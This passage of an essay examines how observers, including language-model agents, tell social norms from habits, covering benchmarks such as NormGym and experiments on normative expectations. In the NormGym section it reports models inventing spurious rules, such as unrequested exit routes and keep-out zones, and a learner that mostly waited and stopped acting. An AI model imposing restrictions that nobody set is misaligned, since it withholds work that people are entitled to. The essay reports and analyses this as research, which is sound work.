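In further experiments, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced each agent with an inexperienced one at the end of a fixed life span. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group could forget obligations attached to particular roles even when agents lived for 600. New agents had few others in the same role to watch, and agents sometimes abandoned a task halfway through because they kept changing which uncertain rules to follow.

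The researchers also put three learners together without any experienced agents. Each one tried out possible rules and watched the others. The learners assumed that they shared norms, which was false at first, so they took one agent's tentative compliance as evidence of a norm and became more likely to comply themselves. In time they converged on the same rules, many of which served no purpose.

Children who enforce rules they have invented could have a similar effect. If a three-year-old tells her friends that they must push the object with the flat side of the wood, and they believe her, their game gains a rule the adult never intended. An observer who arrived later might correctly report that the children had a norm, even though it began as a misunderstanding. This is speculation, because Schmidt and colleagues tested children's reactions to a puppet, not whether the children's rules spread.

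### Later models

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies rule induction to medical data and notes that earlier systems could learn norms that were useless or even irrational. Its agents still assume that everyone shares the same norms and that anyone following a norm does so without exception. Taken literally, the second assumption means that a single breach would rule out a norm, so an observer would wrongly reject a norm of clearing trays in a canteen where one diner in ten leaves a tray.

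*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds people's relationships to the possible explanations for their conduct. In its example, Alice and Bob share several dishes at a restaurant. A standard model would infer that each wanted to taste several dishes and that sharing was an efficient way to do so. The newer model also includes their relationship, since friends may order differently from strangers with the same tastes. This kind of shared influence applies to a pair of people and need not extend to the whole restaurant. Two friends who always clear each other's trays may be following an understanding between themselves, so their habit is weak evidence of what the canteen requires.

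*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) examines desires more closely, describing a Bayesian observer who starts with beliefs about how much a person values other people's welfare and revises them after seeing each ambiguous choice the person makes. This could improve how a network like Tan and Ong's represents desires, since that network allows a person only to want something or not. But understanding one person's motives better does not show whether other people share them. To infer that, the observer would have to allow different people's preferences to be related, as in the second cafeteria calculation.

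*Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) models what people believe about one another's views. It assumes an underlying standard of appropriate behaviour that nobody observes directly. Each person forms a personal view from some information about the standard. Because everyone's view concerns the same standard, a person can use her own to estimate what others think, and can revise both after seeing statistics about behaviour or attitudes. A diner who thinks people ought to return their trays would expect others to think so too, and would become more confident on learning that most of them return theirs.

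This is closer to Bicchieri's account than a model in which a norm is simply present or absent, because it includes what people think others approve of. It also suggests that an outside observer who inferred approval from widespread conduct could make the same mistake as the veiled women in Bicchieri's example.

*NormGym*, which uses language-model agents, groups its norms into families of close variants. This makes it harder for a newcomer to succeed by considering only a few obvious rules, because the newcomer has to choose among several plausible ones and then apply the same way of reasoning to unfamiliar variants.

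Leibo and colleagues raise a deeper objection to dividing conduct into norms and desires. They argue that people form preferences from their memories, their sense of who they are, and the norms of their groups, so preferences are not causes that exist before social life. Someone who calls herself a rock fan is partly describing what people like her listen to. Her taste may change with the company she keeps, but methods that infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that preferences stay the same.

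The fully connected network partly allows for this, since it includes an arrow from norms to desires. But it describes a single scene, and a norm may have shaped the desire years earlier. A woman who grew up where everyone insisted on returning trays may now dislike leaving one behind, even in a city where nobody cares. Someone who watched her only in the new city would see her act on the preference but not see the norm that produced it.

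## How language-model agents tell norms from habits

The newcomer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation chose among 68 candidate rules that the researchers had written. A language model that enters an unfamiliar community has no such list, so it has to think of possible rules itself, then work out which of the behaviors it sees are required and which are only what the members happen to do.

Two studies from autumn 2026, one by Wynn and colleagues in October and *NormGym* in November, tested how well models tell norms from habits. Gillian Hadfield co-authored both, and both try to measure what she calls *normative competence*, the ability to notice sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and change conduct accordingly. Both studies therefore treat a norm as a rule that a community enforces, and a habit as a regularity that it doesn't enforce.

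Earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent could see all the sanctions in its group. Each agent had a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motive to punish whatever the group punished. Norms emerged in these groups. In 2022, Köster and others reported that arbitrary rules helped artificial agents learn to comply with rules and enforce them.

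Trial and error can also teach an agent the wrong lesson. For comparison with language models, *NormGym* trained a simple reinforcement learner separately on each norm for a million steps. The learner completed all its tasks in the familiar setting when violations and collisions carried no penalty, but achieved 10.7 per cent of its goals when they did. With penalties, it waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing else. It had apparently learned that moving was risky, but not which moves the norm forbade.

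### Fifty arbitrary rules

*NormGym* is set on a grid laid out as a public place such as a café, bank or library. Between six and ten agents move around it, wearing orange, green or blue shirts to show their social group. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or wait. Simple planning programs control the other agents.

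One hidden norm applies throughout each episode. It might allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require the queue at the counter to bend left, or require anyone in an orange shirt to leave by the left door, anyone in green by the bottom door and anyone in blue by the right door. The rules are arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by recalling etiquette from its training data. It is physically possible to violate the norm, but a red cross then appears beside the offender for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each goal.

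The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, watching the others while pursuing its own goals. After each step, it writes down what it believes the norm is and how confident it is. One of the other agents always ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see violations. The researchers then hold the newcomer's last written belief fixed and test it in new episodes, three in the café and three in a layout the newcomer hasn't seen. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. *Joint success* means the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

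The table gives the scores published in November 2026, in per cent. Task success is the share of goals reached, whether or not the newcomer broke the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Four small open models | 0 to 3.3 | 0 to 4.0 | 3.0 to 49.7 |
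| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models than these, so the scores are not a ceiling on what current systems can do.

Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule rather than not being able to follow it. The gap was widest for queues, where Sol succeeded in 20.8 per cent of episodes on its own and 91.7 per cent when it knew the rule. Opus 5 did much better than Sol with queues, at 66.7 per cent, but worse on norms about sharing seats, doors and space, at 30.3 per cent compared with Sol's 48.5.

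The human figure of 88.0 per cent is a poor guide to how an average person would do. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a random set of 25, an average of four attempts per norm, and the researchers counted only the best attempt for each because they wanted to show that people could solve the tasks.

Models also added rules of their own. The researchers used Sol to classify each statement in the models' final beliefs. It classified 43 per cent of Opus 5's rules as spurious, meaning they were neither part of the norm nor implied by it, and another 29 per cent as restatements of the instructions. In one case Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent left, then added a required exit route and areas that agents had to keep out of. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer made similar mistakes. An unnecessary restriction isn't penalised in this test as long as the newcomer can still reach its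 goals, which may explain why Opus 5 came first despite these extra rules.

### Learning from one's own violations

The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

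In one episode, Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. One such move was enough to refute the belief, because *NormGym* penalizes every violation immediately. Sol kept the belief until step 96, when it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

This result matters for learning by observation alone, because a passive observer has no violations of her own to learn from and must rely on the evidence these models used least. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own violations.

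The way the models received the evidence may explain part of the difference. The program described the newcomer's own penalties in words and stored them in the newcomer's memory, including up to five older ones. It showed other agents' penalties only as crosses in the picture, which vanished after one step. A model had no later record of a cross unless it had mentioned the cross in its written reasoning. A fairer comparison would store everyone's penalties in the same form. Even so, a model had more than 50 steps in which it could have checked its belief about social groups against the picture, which showed nobody being penalised.

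The researchers also tried to train the missing skill. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others of the same general kinds. In one exercise, the model judged whether another agent's move broke the norm, given the history so far. Its accuracy on unfamiliar norms rose from 53.4 per cent, close to guessing, to 79.9 per cent, but this model's joint success in the full test was still zero. Combining that exercise with practice in choosing permitted moves gave the best result, which was only 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 episodes.

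Even after training, the model barely revised its beliefs after observing what happened to other agents. It could judge another agent's move when asked about it, but it didn't use such judgements during its own task. Whether larger models would gain more from the same training is unknown.

### A debate with an unspoken rule

Wynn and colleagues built a community of two GPT-5 nano agents that discuss hard multiple-choice questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B. The members know a norm about how to write messages and always follow it. If the newcomer's last message also follows it, they share their reasoning. Otherwise, each replies only "No response."

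The newcomer has a reason to care because the members' reasoning helps it answer correctly. It only watches at first, and takes part increasingly often over 50 questions. The researchers wrote 48 norms. Some require an ordinary feature, such as a light-bulb emoji or fewer than 30 words. Others require invented words, such as opening a message with "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal".

A red cross appears at the moment of a single move, so the newcomer knows who did wrong and when. A silent refusal is harder to interpret because it applies to a whole message, and anything the message included or left out might be the cause.

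The newcomer mostly failed to follow the norm with only a record of its last ten debates, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. The researchers conclude that memory is not enough. However, the newcomer's instructions didn't mention norms and told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if other agents would not engage. It may therefore have failed because it didn't realise there was a rule to look for, rather than because it looked for one and guessed wrong.

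The researchers then added a *normative module*, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They compared four designs, each running on one of several language models.

| Module | How it produces the message | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to match the members' style, without stating a rule | Members' conversations |
| Infer + Edit | States a rule, then rewrites the draft to fit it | Members' conversations |
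| Contrastive | States a rule that separates accepted from refused messages | Members' conversations and the newcomer's refused messages |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly each enforces it, then states a rule | Members' and newcomer's messages |

Modules helped considerably, but the results varied. Direct Edit was the most reliable, and its messages followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. This makes normative competence harder to measure, because Direct Edit simply imitates and has no step for separating enforced features from the rest. Infer + Edit, which tries to state the rule, reached 63 per cent with the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B.

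A model can score low despite understanding a community's norm. Modules did well at inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase but badly at using a word an exact number of times, which is hard for a language model even when it knows the rule. Two equivalent rules could also produce very different results. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit opened with "gramblix" in 62 per cent of cases where that was the norm, but with "zorbax" in fewer than 2 per cent of cases where the norm required it.

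### Copying habits along with the rule

To test whether the modules could tell a norm from a habit, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. In their example, the norm is to include a smiley face, but one member also writes in lower case and another likes exclamation marks. A careful observer could see that neither quirk is compulsory, because members who use capitals or avoid exclamation marks still get full replies.

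The modules copied the quirks anyway. Those that followed the norm most often also tended to copy the quirks most often, and many copied them more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, did somewhat better but still copied the quirks.

The modules' written rules suggest real confusion about which features are compulsory. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module identified it, but wrote that every response must also contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module left the star out of its rule and required only "velmish". Copying every feature would not by itself show this confusion, because a newcomer unsure which ones matter might include them all as a precaution. An extra star in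 a message does almost no harm, while leaving out a required one means losing the other agents' help.

The researchers then made copying hard by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that distinguished optional features from the norm could have dropped the sonnet and still followed the norm. Instead, accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half with every module.

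Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. They contrast this with preschoolers, who copy more selectively when copying has a downside. But the children in Zhao's experiment still copied steps that had a downside when those steps looked like a ritual, and writing a sonnet before every answer also looks rather like one.

The experiment with the word limit also made the quirks longer, replacing a symbol or a word with whole sections of text. Longer quirks take up more of the conversations that a module learns from, so they may be harder to ignore even without the limit. Running the same long quirks with and without the limit would show how much of the decline was due to it. Whatever the result, the modules would still have failed to tell the norm from the quirks, since a newcomer that could do so would have had no reason to write the sonnet in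 either case.

### Why the two studies disagree about habits

*NormGym* included a similar test with a more encouraging result. The researchers took eight norms on which Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned. Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight, but did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of these, the other agents paused after every move. Sol took the pauses as a sign of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

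| | *NormGym* | Debate community |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller models, up to Gemma 4 31B |
| Who shows the habit | Every other agent | Individual members |
| Sanction | A cross beside the offender after the forbidden move | No useful reply to a whole message |
| What the newcomer chooses | One of five actions | The full text of an answer |
| Main measure | Reaches both goals without a violation | How often it copies any habit |

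Sol is much more capable than the models in the debate modules, which may be the main reason for its better result. What the newcomer could see others do doesn't explain the difference. In the debates, one member's behaviour showed that the other's quirk was optional, but in *NormGym* everyone shared the habit. Sol could have learned that the habit was optional only by going without it and receiving no cross. *NormGym*'s clear, immediate sanctions made this much easier than it would have been in the debates.

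The choice of norms also favoured Sol. It had already learned all eight without distractions, and none concerned queues, its weakest area. An irrelevant habit usually didn't prevent Sol from learning these norms, but the test doesn't show how it would do with norms that were already hard to find.

The two studies also counted different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied quirk, even when the message also followed the norm. Joint success in *NormGym* ignores harmless copying, so a newcomer that imitated the pauses would take longer to reach its goals but could still get full marks. For norms about when or how to move, the extra habit was that everyone left by the same door. The newcomer's own task already specified which door to use, so it had little reason to copy the others, whether or not it took their habit for a norm.

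The results are compatible, since Sol may have found the norm and also copied some habits, as the more successful debate modules did. Counting how often Sol paused, or giving it the debate task, would show whether it is really more selective.

### What the tests leave out

In both studies, there is always a norm to find. *NormGym* tells the newcomer to infer the norm the group is following, and three of the four debate modules receive instructions that refer to a hidden rule or criterion. Neither study places a newcomer in a community that has habits but no norm, where the right conclusion would be that nothing is required. Such a trial would show how often models infer a norm where none exists. Opus 5 added spurious rules to true ones, which suggests that this error might be common.

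The learning agents also always have a violation to learn from. In *NormGym*, one agent ignores the norm throughout the learning period. The debating members never break their norm, but they respond with silence as soon as the newcomer does. An observer of a canteen where everybody returns their trays would see neither a violation nor a response to one.

Because every violation brings a sanction, the tests also can't separate an agent that accepts a rule from one that only avoids penalties. Hadfield's wider research agenda distinguishes competence from *normative compliance*, which means following a community's rules even when a breach would probably go unpunished. To measure compliance, a test would need violations that only the researchers can see. The agenda also proposes institutions that AI agents could consult when a rule is unclear, such as representative juries with rulings they could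 look up. Agents would then no longer have to rely on watching others or breaking rules to learn what the rules are.

Two other studies test models in group chats, again with a norm always present. In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), scripted members follow a hidden norm, give the model chances to break it, and sanction the model when it does. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) comes closer to pure observation. The model reads a conversation in which other people demonstrate a local norm, then replies to a final message, and its reply shows whether it has understood the norm.

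None of these tests is about norms in Bicchieri's sense. The planning programs in *NormGym* avoid forbidden moves because the researchers excluded those moves from the programs' calculations, not because the programs have expectations about what others do or approve of. A model could get a perfect score without inferring why anyone complies. The tests show whether a model can tell sanctioned regularities from unsanctioned ones, but not whether it can tell a social norm from a shared preference that people defend with complaints.

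*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) uses Bicchieri's distinction to study language-model agents. Twelve agents, in groups of four, play 20 rounds of a game in which each receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60 per cent and the group divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.4 points for each point it contributes. After every round, each agent privately reports which contribution it thinks is typical and which it thinks is socially acceptable.

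The agents came to agree more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable. In the full version of the game, where they could also discuss contributions and tended to be grouped with agents they had rated well, the spread of their answers fell from 0.99 points to 0.13 for typical contributions and from 1.04 to 0.37 for acceptable ones. Someone who watched only the contributions would have seen the group's behavior settle, with no sign that its members still disagreed about what one ought to give.

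However, the agents reported what they themselves thought was socially acceptable. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think is acceptable, but Muralidharan and colleagues chose to ask the simpler question. The reports also affected how the agents played, because they saw their own earlier answers when making later decisions. Adding the questions raised average contributions with all four models tested, by 0.58 to 1.39 points out of 10.

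## What asking the community adds

Muralidharan and colleagues did not measure normative expectations. Measuring them requires some way to encourage careful answers about what other people think, so researchers turn the question into a guess they can check and pay people for guessing correctly.

### Two ways of measuring expectations

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, pioneered a two-step method. In the canteen, an investigator would first ask a hundred diners whether people ought to return their trays. She doesn't pay for these answers, because an opinion has no correct answer. Suppose 60 say yes. She then asks diners to guess how many said yes, and pays those who guess accurately. If the typical guess is 90, most diners greatly overestimate support for the rule. She can measure empirical expectations in the same way, by paying for accurate guesses about how many trays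 people return.

Krupka and Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, proposed a method that doesn't ask for personal opinions. People read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the most common one in the session. Any rating would win if everyone chose it, but they can't talk to one another, so each looks for the answer that the others are most likely to find obvious. Krupka and Weber assume that a shared norm, if there is one, will supply that answer.

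In the canteen example, a diner's log-odds of returning her tray were *b* + *J·m* + *L·m·n*. The table uses invented answers to show how much of this formula each question would reveal.

| What the investigator asks | What she learns | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Should people return their trays? | Personal normative beliefs, which are not in the formula | 60% say yes |
| How many diners said yes? (paid) | *n*, the normative expectation | 0.9 |
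| How many diners return their trays? (paid) | *m*, the empirical expectation | 0.9 |
| Which rating will the others choose? (paid) | How appropriate people expect others to call each act, which is related to *n* | Leaving a tray is "very inappropriate" |

The coordination game can also show differences of degree, such as whether leaving a neat tray is less bad than leaving a spilt one. But it can't show whether people privately agree with the ratings. If every diner thought the rule silly but believed the others took it seriously, they would all choose "very inappropriate" and win the money. With the two-step method, the investigator could detect this by comparing the diners' own opinions with their guesses about what others think.

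Krupka and Weber used two versions of the dictator game to test whether their ratings predict behavior. In the standard version, one player has $10 and may give some to a stranger who has nothing. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and one may give or take up to $5. The same final divisions are possible in both. The researchers had 115 people each rate the options in one version. For an $8–$2 division, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate" when it meant giving $2, and "very inappropriate" when it meant taking $3.

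Different people then played for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 18 per cent of 33 dictators split the money equally in the standard version, compared with 37 per cent of 49 in the bully version. The ratings had predicted a difference in this direction. Someone who cared only about the final division would have chosen the same in both versions. However, the dictators might have disliked taking money regardless of what others thought. Krupka and Weber did not measure the dictators' own expectations, so they could not check whether those who expected more disapproval took less.

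### Showing that conduct depends on expectations

Suppose the investigator finds that *m* and *n* are both 0.9. All three explanations of the canteen's 90 per cent return rate assumed these values, so she still can't choose between them. Diners who clear their tables only because they hate mess may still be well aware of what the others think. A low *n* would be more informative, because a social norm could not be keeping the tables clear if hardly anyone believed that the others thought one ought to return trays.

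High expectations are evidence of a social norm only if people would act differently without them. To find out, the investigator could give comparable groups of diners different information about the others and count the trays each group returns. Suppose she gets these results:

| *m* | *n* | Trays returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 67% | 0.72 |

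Only *n* differs between the top two rows. Their log-odds differ by 2.16, which must equal *L* × 0.9 × 0.8, so *L* is 3. The log-odds of the top and bottom rows differ by 1.48, which must equal 0.4*J* + 0.36*L*, so *J* is 1 and *b* is −1.13. The investigator can solve for all three values because she has three equations, whereas counting trays on ordinary days gave her only one.

Her calculation relies on the formula being right and on the diners believing what she tells them. She also has to change one expectation without changing the other, which is difficult in practice.

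### Dictators with conflicting information

*Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bicchieri and Xiao varied both expectations in a dictator game. Some dictators learned that most others had been fair, giving at least 40 per cent of the money, or that most had been selfish, giving 20 per cent or less. Others learned what most dictators thought one ought to give. Another group received conflicting information of both kinds, learning either that fairness was common but not approved of, or the reverse.

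Dictators shared fairly more often when they heard that fairness was common or approved of than when they heard the same about selfishness. When the two messages conflicted, it made no difference which one favoured fairness. Norm followers, who need both expectations, would behave this way, but the result could also mean that the two messages were equally persuasive.

Bicchieri and Xiao also found that, in these conflicting cases, dictators' beliefs about what other dictators did predicted their own choices. Their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for those first beliefs. This suggests that people are unlikely to follow a norm that they think everyone else breaks. But the researchers randomly assigned the information the dictators received, not their beliefs. A selfish dictator may assume that other people are selfish because she is,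 in which case her belief would predict her choice without causing it.

Raihani and McAuliffe got a different result with 1,200 online dictators, each dividing $1. Some read that most players gave at least 50 cents, some read "It is suggested that" they give at least 50 cents, and a control group read an irrelevant fact about people's ages. Only the suggestion had a clear effect. Their statistical model implies that about 39 per cent of the control group gave at least 50 cents, compared with 48 per cent of those told what most players did and 63 per cent of those who read the suggestion.

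The two studies are hard to compare because the suggestion seemed to come from the experimenters. Players may have complied out of deference to them, without believing anything about what other players thought. The message about what most players did may also have had little effect because some players didn't believe it, though Raihani and McAuliffe see no particular reason to suspect this.

### An arbitrary rule at a traffic light

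Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied a rule with no obvious purpose. Across four sets of experiments, they recruited 14,034 participants, most of them online. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line while their earnings fell by one unit a second from a starting sum of 20. There was a red light on the way, and the researchers told participants that the rule was to wait until it turned green. Waiting cost participants about half their earnings. They were anonymous and alone, and breaking the rule hurt nobody and carried no punishment.

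Even so, 70 per cent of 4,970 participants waited. Among another 2,762, who had to answer questions about the cost before they started, 58 per cent waited.

The researchers then measured expectations. Using Krupka and Weber's method, they found that nearly 80 per cent of 99 raters called waiting very appropriate. Another 95 people guessed what share of participants had waited, and their median guess was 60 per cent, close to the actual share. Other participants said whether they would wait at each of five levels of disapproval, or at each of five levels of compliance by others.

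| | Disapproval of rule-breaking varied (158 people) | Compliance by others varied (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Waited when the share was 0–20% | 35% | 29% |
| Waited when the share was 81–100% | 56% | 56% |
| Waited at every level | 19% | 20% |
| Never waited | 29% | 34% |
| Waited once the share was high enough | 30% | 31% |
| Answers did not rise steadily with the share | 22% | 15% |

The people who waited once the share was high enough resemble Bicchieri's conditional followers. But each person considered only one kind of expectation, so the results can't show how many people needed both. Gächter and colleagues treat the fifth or so who always waited as a rough measure of intrinsic respect for rules. Some of these people may instead have been obeying the researchers, who had written the rule.

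People may not do what they say they would, so the researchers also showed participants circles that replayed the moves of earlier players. Of the participants who repeated the task without seeing anyone else, 77 per cent waited, compared with 55 per cent of those who watched six others all break the rule. Watching others obey made no significant difference.

In a separate test with 490 people, seeing others break the rule also made rule-breaking seem less socially inappropriate, although waiting seemed just as appropriate as before. Information about what people do can therefore change both expectations. If the canteen's investigator lowers *m* by telling diners that many people leave their trays, *n* may fall too, so she must measure both again before solving her equations.

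The last set of experiments added other reasons to obey. In a new baseline group, 55 per cent waited. When breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61 per cent waited. Adding a 10 per cent risk of losing all one's earnings made almost no further difference, but a 90 per cent risk raised the share who waited to 78 per cent. Most of the compliance therefore did not depend on punishment, and an observer who looked only for sanctions in the baseline group would have found none.

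### What Saudi husbands believed about one another

Outside the laboratory, people's expectations may be wrong. In a study published in 2020, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott questioned 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Few Saudi women had jobs, and under the custom of guardianship, husbands typically made the final decision on whether their wives could work. Someone who observed only how few wives worked outside the home might have concluded that their husbands disapproved.

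In private, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked each man to guess how many of the others in his session had agreed, and rewarded accurate guesses. About three-quarters guessed too low. A record of which wives had jobs could not have shown that most of the men supported women working, or that most underestimated how many of the others did.

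This is pluralistic ignorance, as among the women who wore veils because each thought the others expected it. Such a mistake can sustain itself. A man who supports women working outside the home but fears his neighbours' disapproval may keep his wife at home and say nothing, so his neighbours assume he opposes it, as he assumes they do.

The researchers told a random half of the men how many in their session had actually agreed. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. Six per cent of the informed men's wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The difference in how many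 worked outside the home was small and not statistically significant.

Because the men who received the information were chosen at random, the information must have caused the additional sign-ups. This is good evidence that some husbands' behavior depended on what they believed other men thought. But some may have taken the other men's support as a sign that jobs for women were safer or more worthwhile than they had thought. Most of the informed men still chose the gift card, so mistaken beliefs about other men were probably not the only obstacle.

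### When answers mislead

People may give answers that sound good. This *social desirability bias* can affect both parts of the two-step method. Suppose 40 of the hundred diners believe in the tray rule, and another 20 say they do to seem considerate. A diner who suspects this will guess 60, because the investigator pays for predicting the answers, including the insincere ones. The investigator will then overestimate how much support diners think the rule has.

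Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022), in *Measuring Norms*, tried to produce this bias. They used a variant of the dictator game in which third parties might impose sanctions, giving some respondents a reason to misreport their opinions. The effect on measured norms was relatively small and not statistically significant. Exploratory results suggest that the bias depends on whether people are aware of the incentive to misreport, so the method may be less reliable for sensitive local norms, where everyone knows which answer is safe.

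Bursztyn and his co-authors checked for the bias by giving men a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with, so no one had to reveal his view of any one statement. They estimated that about 80 per cent of the men supported women working, fewer than had said so when asked directly but still a large majority.

Honest answers can be ambiguous too. *Diagnosing Norms* uses the hypothetical example of asking two people, Anan and Dayo, whether a wife should refrain from adultery. Both say yes, Anan because adulterers get caught and Dayo because adultery is a breach of trust. If adultery became impossible to detect, Anan could easily change her mind, but Dayo would not. Similarly, a diner who says people should return their trays may mean only that the cleaner is bad-tempered.

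An investigator may also ask about the wrong people. *Diagnosing Norms* mentions a Pakistani man in Milan who killed his daughter because he thought she had dishonoured the family. He had lived in the city for twenty years but cared only about the honour code of relatives and friends in his home village. Questions about his Italian neighbours' views would not have revealed the expectations that mattered to him.

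Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, show how much the answer can change with the choice of group. They asked 155 students at an American business school, born in 19 countries, to rate tips for a $10 lunch. The students tried to match the ratings of other students at the university, and also those of students born in their own country. Students from countries where people tip less than Americans do chose a best tip about 3 percentage points higher when matching the university than when matching their compatriots. Their answers about their own countries correlated only moderately (0.40) with travel guides' descriptions of tipping there. For punctuality, the correlation was just 0.15.

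Some rules never come up in answers because people follow them without thinking. According to Bicchieri, people may notice the force of deeply held prohibitions only when someone breaks one. If the investigator asks diners to list the canteen's rules, they will probably mention trays but may not think to say that one doesn't eat from a stranger's plate. The coordination game would help only if she had already thought to include that act. She might get the idea by watching how people react when a small child reaches for someone else's chips.

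### What people say when nobody asks

Diners also talk about trays unprompted. A researcher who writes down what they say is still only observing, but the record then includes statements of belief, which a record without speech can't include.

| Overheard remark | What it expresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't eat next to dirty plates." | A private taste | Whether she would clear her own table without that taste |
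| "Everyone here takes theirs back." | An empirical expectation | Whether she copies the others or only describes them |
| "People ought to clear up." | A personal normative belief | Whether she thinks the others agree |
| "They'll think you're rude if you leave that." | A normative expectation | Whether this belief affects her own conduct |
| "I only left mine because nobody else bothers." | Dependence on what others do | Whether it is the real reason or an excuse |

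Advice to newcomers is especially useful. Someone who quietly tells a new colleague to take his tray back, because people here mind if he doesn't, is stating a normative expectation. She has less reason to show off her virtue than someone who scolds a stranger in public. If she adds that nobody bothers after two o'clock, the observer also learns something about when the rule applies. But she could be wrong about her colleagues, or overcautious on the newcomer's behalf.

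Unlike a reproach, a complaint made after the offender has left can't get the tray moved or free the table. A diner who tells a friend that the man was inconsiderate is expressing a judgement, and probably expects her friend to share it. The friend may nod out of politeness, so agreement from several people who don't know one another would be stronger evidence.

People sometimes justify what they did by naming the expectations that moved them. Bicchieri quotes the writer Yotam Feldner on men who had killed female relatives for family honour. In their confessions, the men repeatedly said that their family, clan or village had expected and encouraged them to do it. They were citing a normative expectation as their reason for killing. Observation alone would show only the killing and perhaps how the neighbours treated the family afterwards. But a man who has confessed to murder has a motive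 to share the blame, so his account may not be reliable.

Listeners' responses to an excuse may reveal more than the excuse itself. If a diner says she didn't clear her tray because nobody else does, and her companions accept this, they are apparently treating the rule as a social norm. If they reply that other people's laziness is no excuse, they are treating it more like a moral rule. Either response is informative even if the excuse was not her real reason.

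Unprompted talk is not a representative sample of what people think. Diners mention a rule when someone breaks it or doesn't know it, and may never mention one that everybody follows. Some people also defend rules they don't believe in, as the students in the wine tasting did. People who think their view is unpopular may keep it to themselves, so conversation can spread the mistaken beliefs about others' views that an observer needs to detect. In Riyadh, an eavesdropper might have heard few men speak up for women working outside the home and underestimated their support, as the men themselves did. The researchers asked every man in the room, including those who would not have raised the subject, and so found that most supported it.
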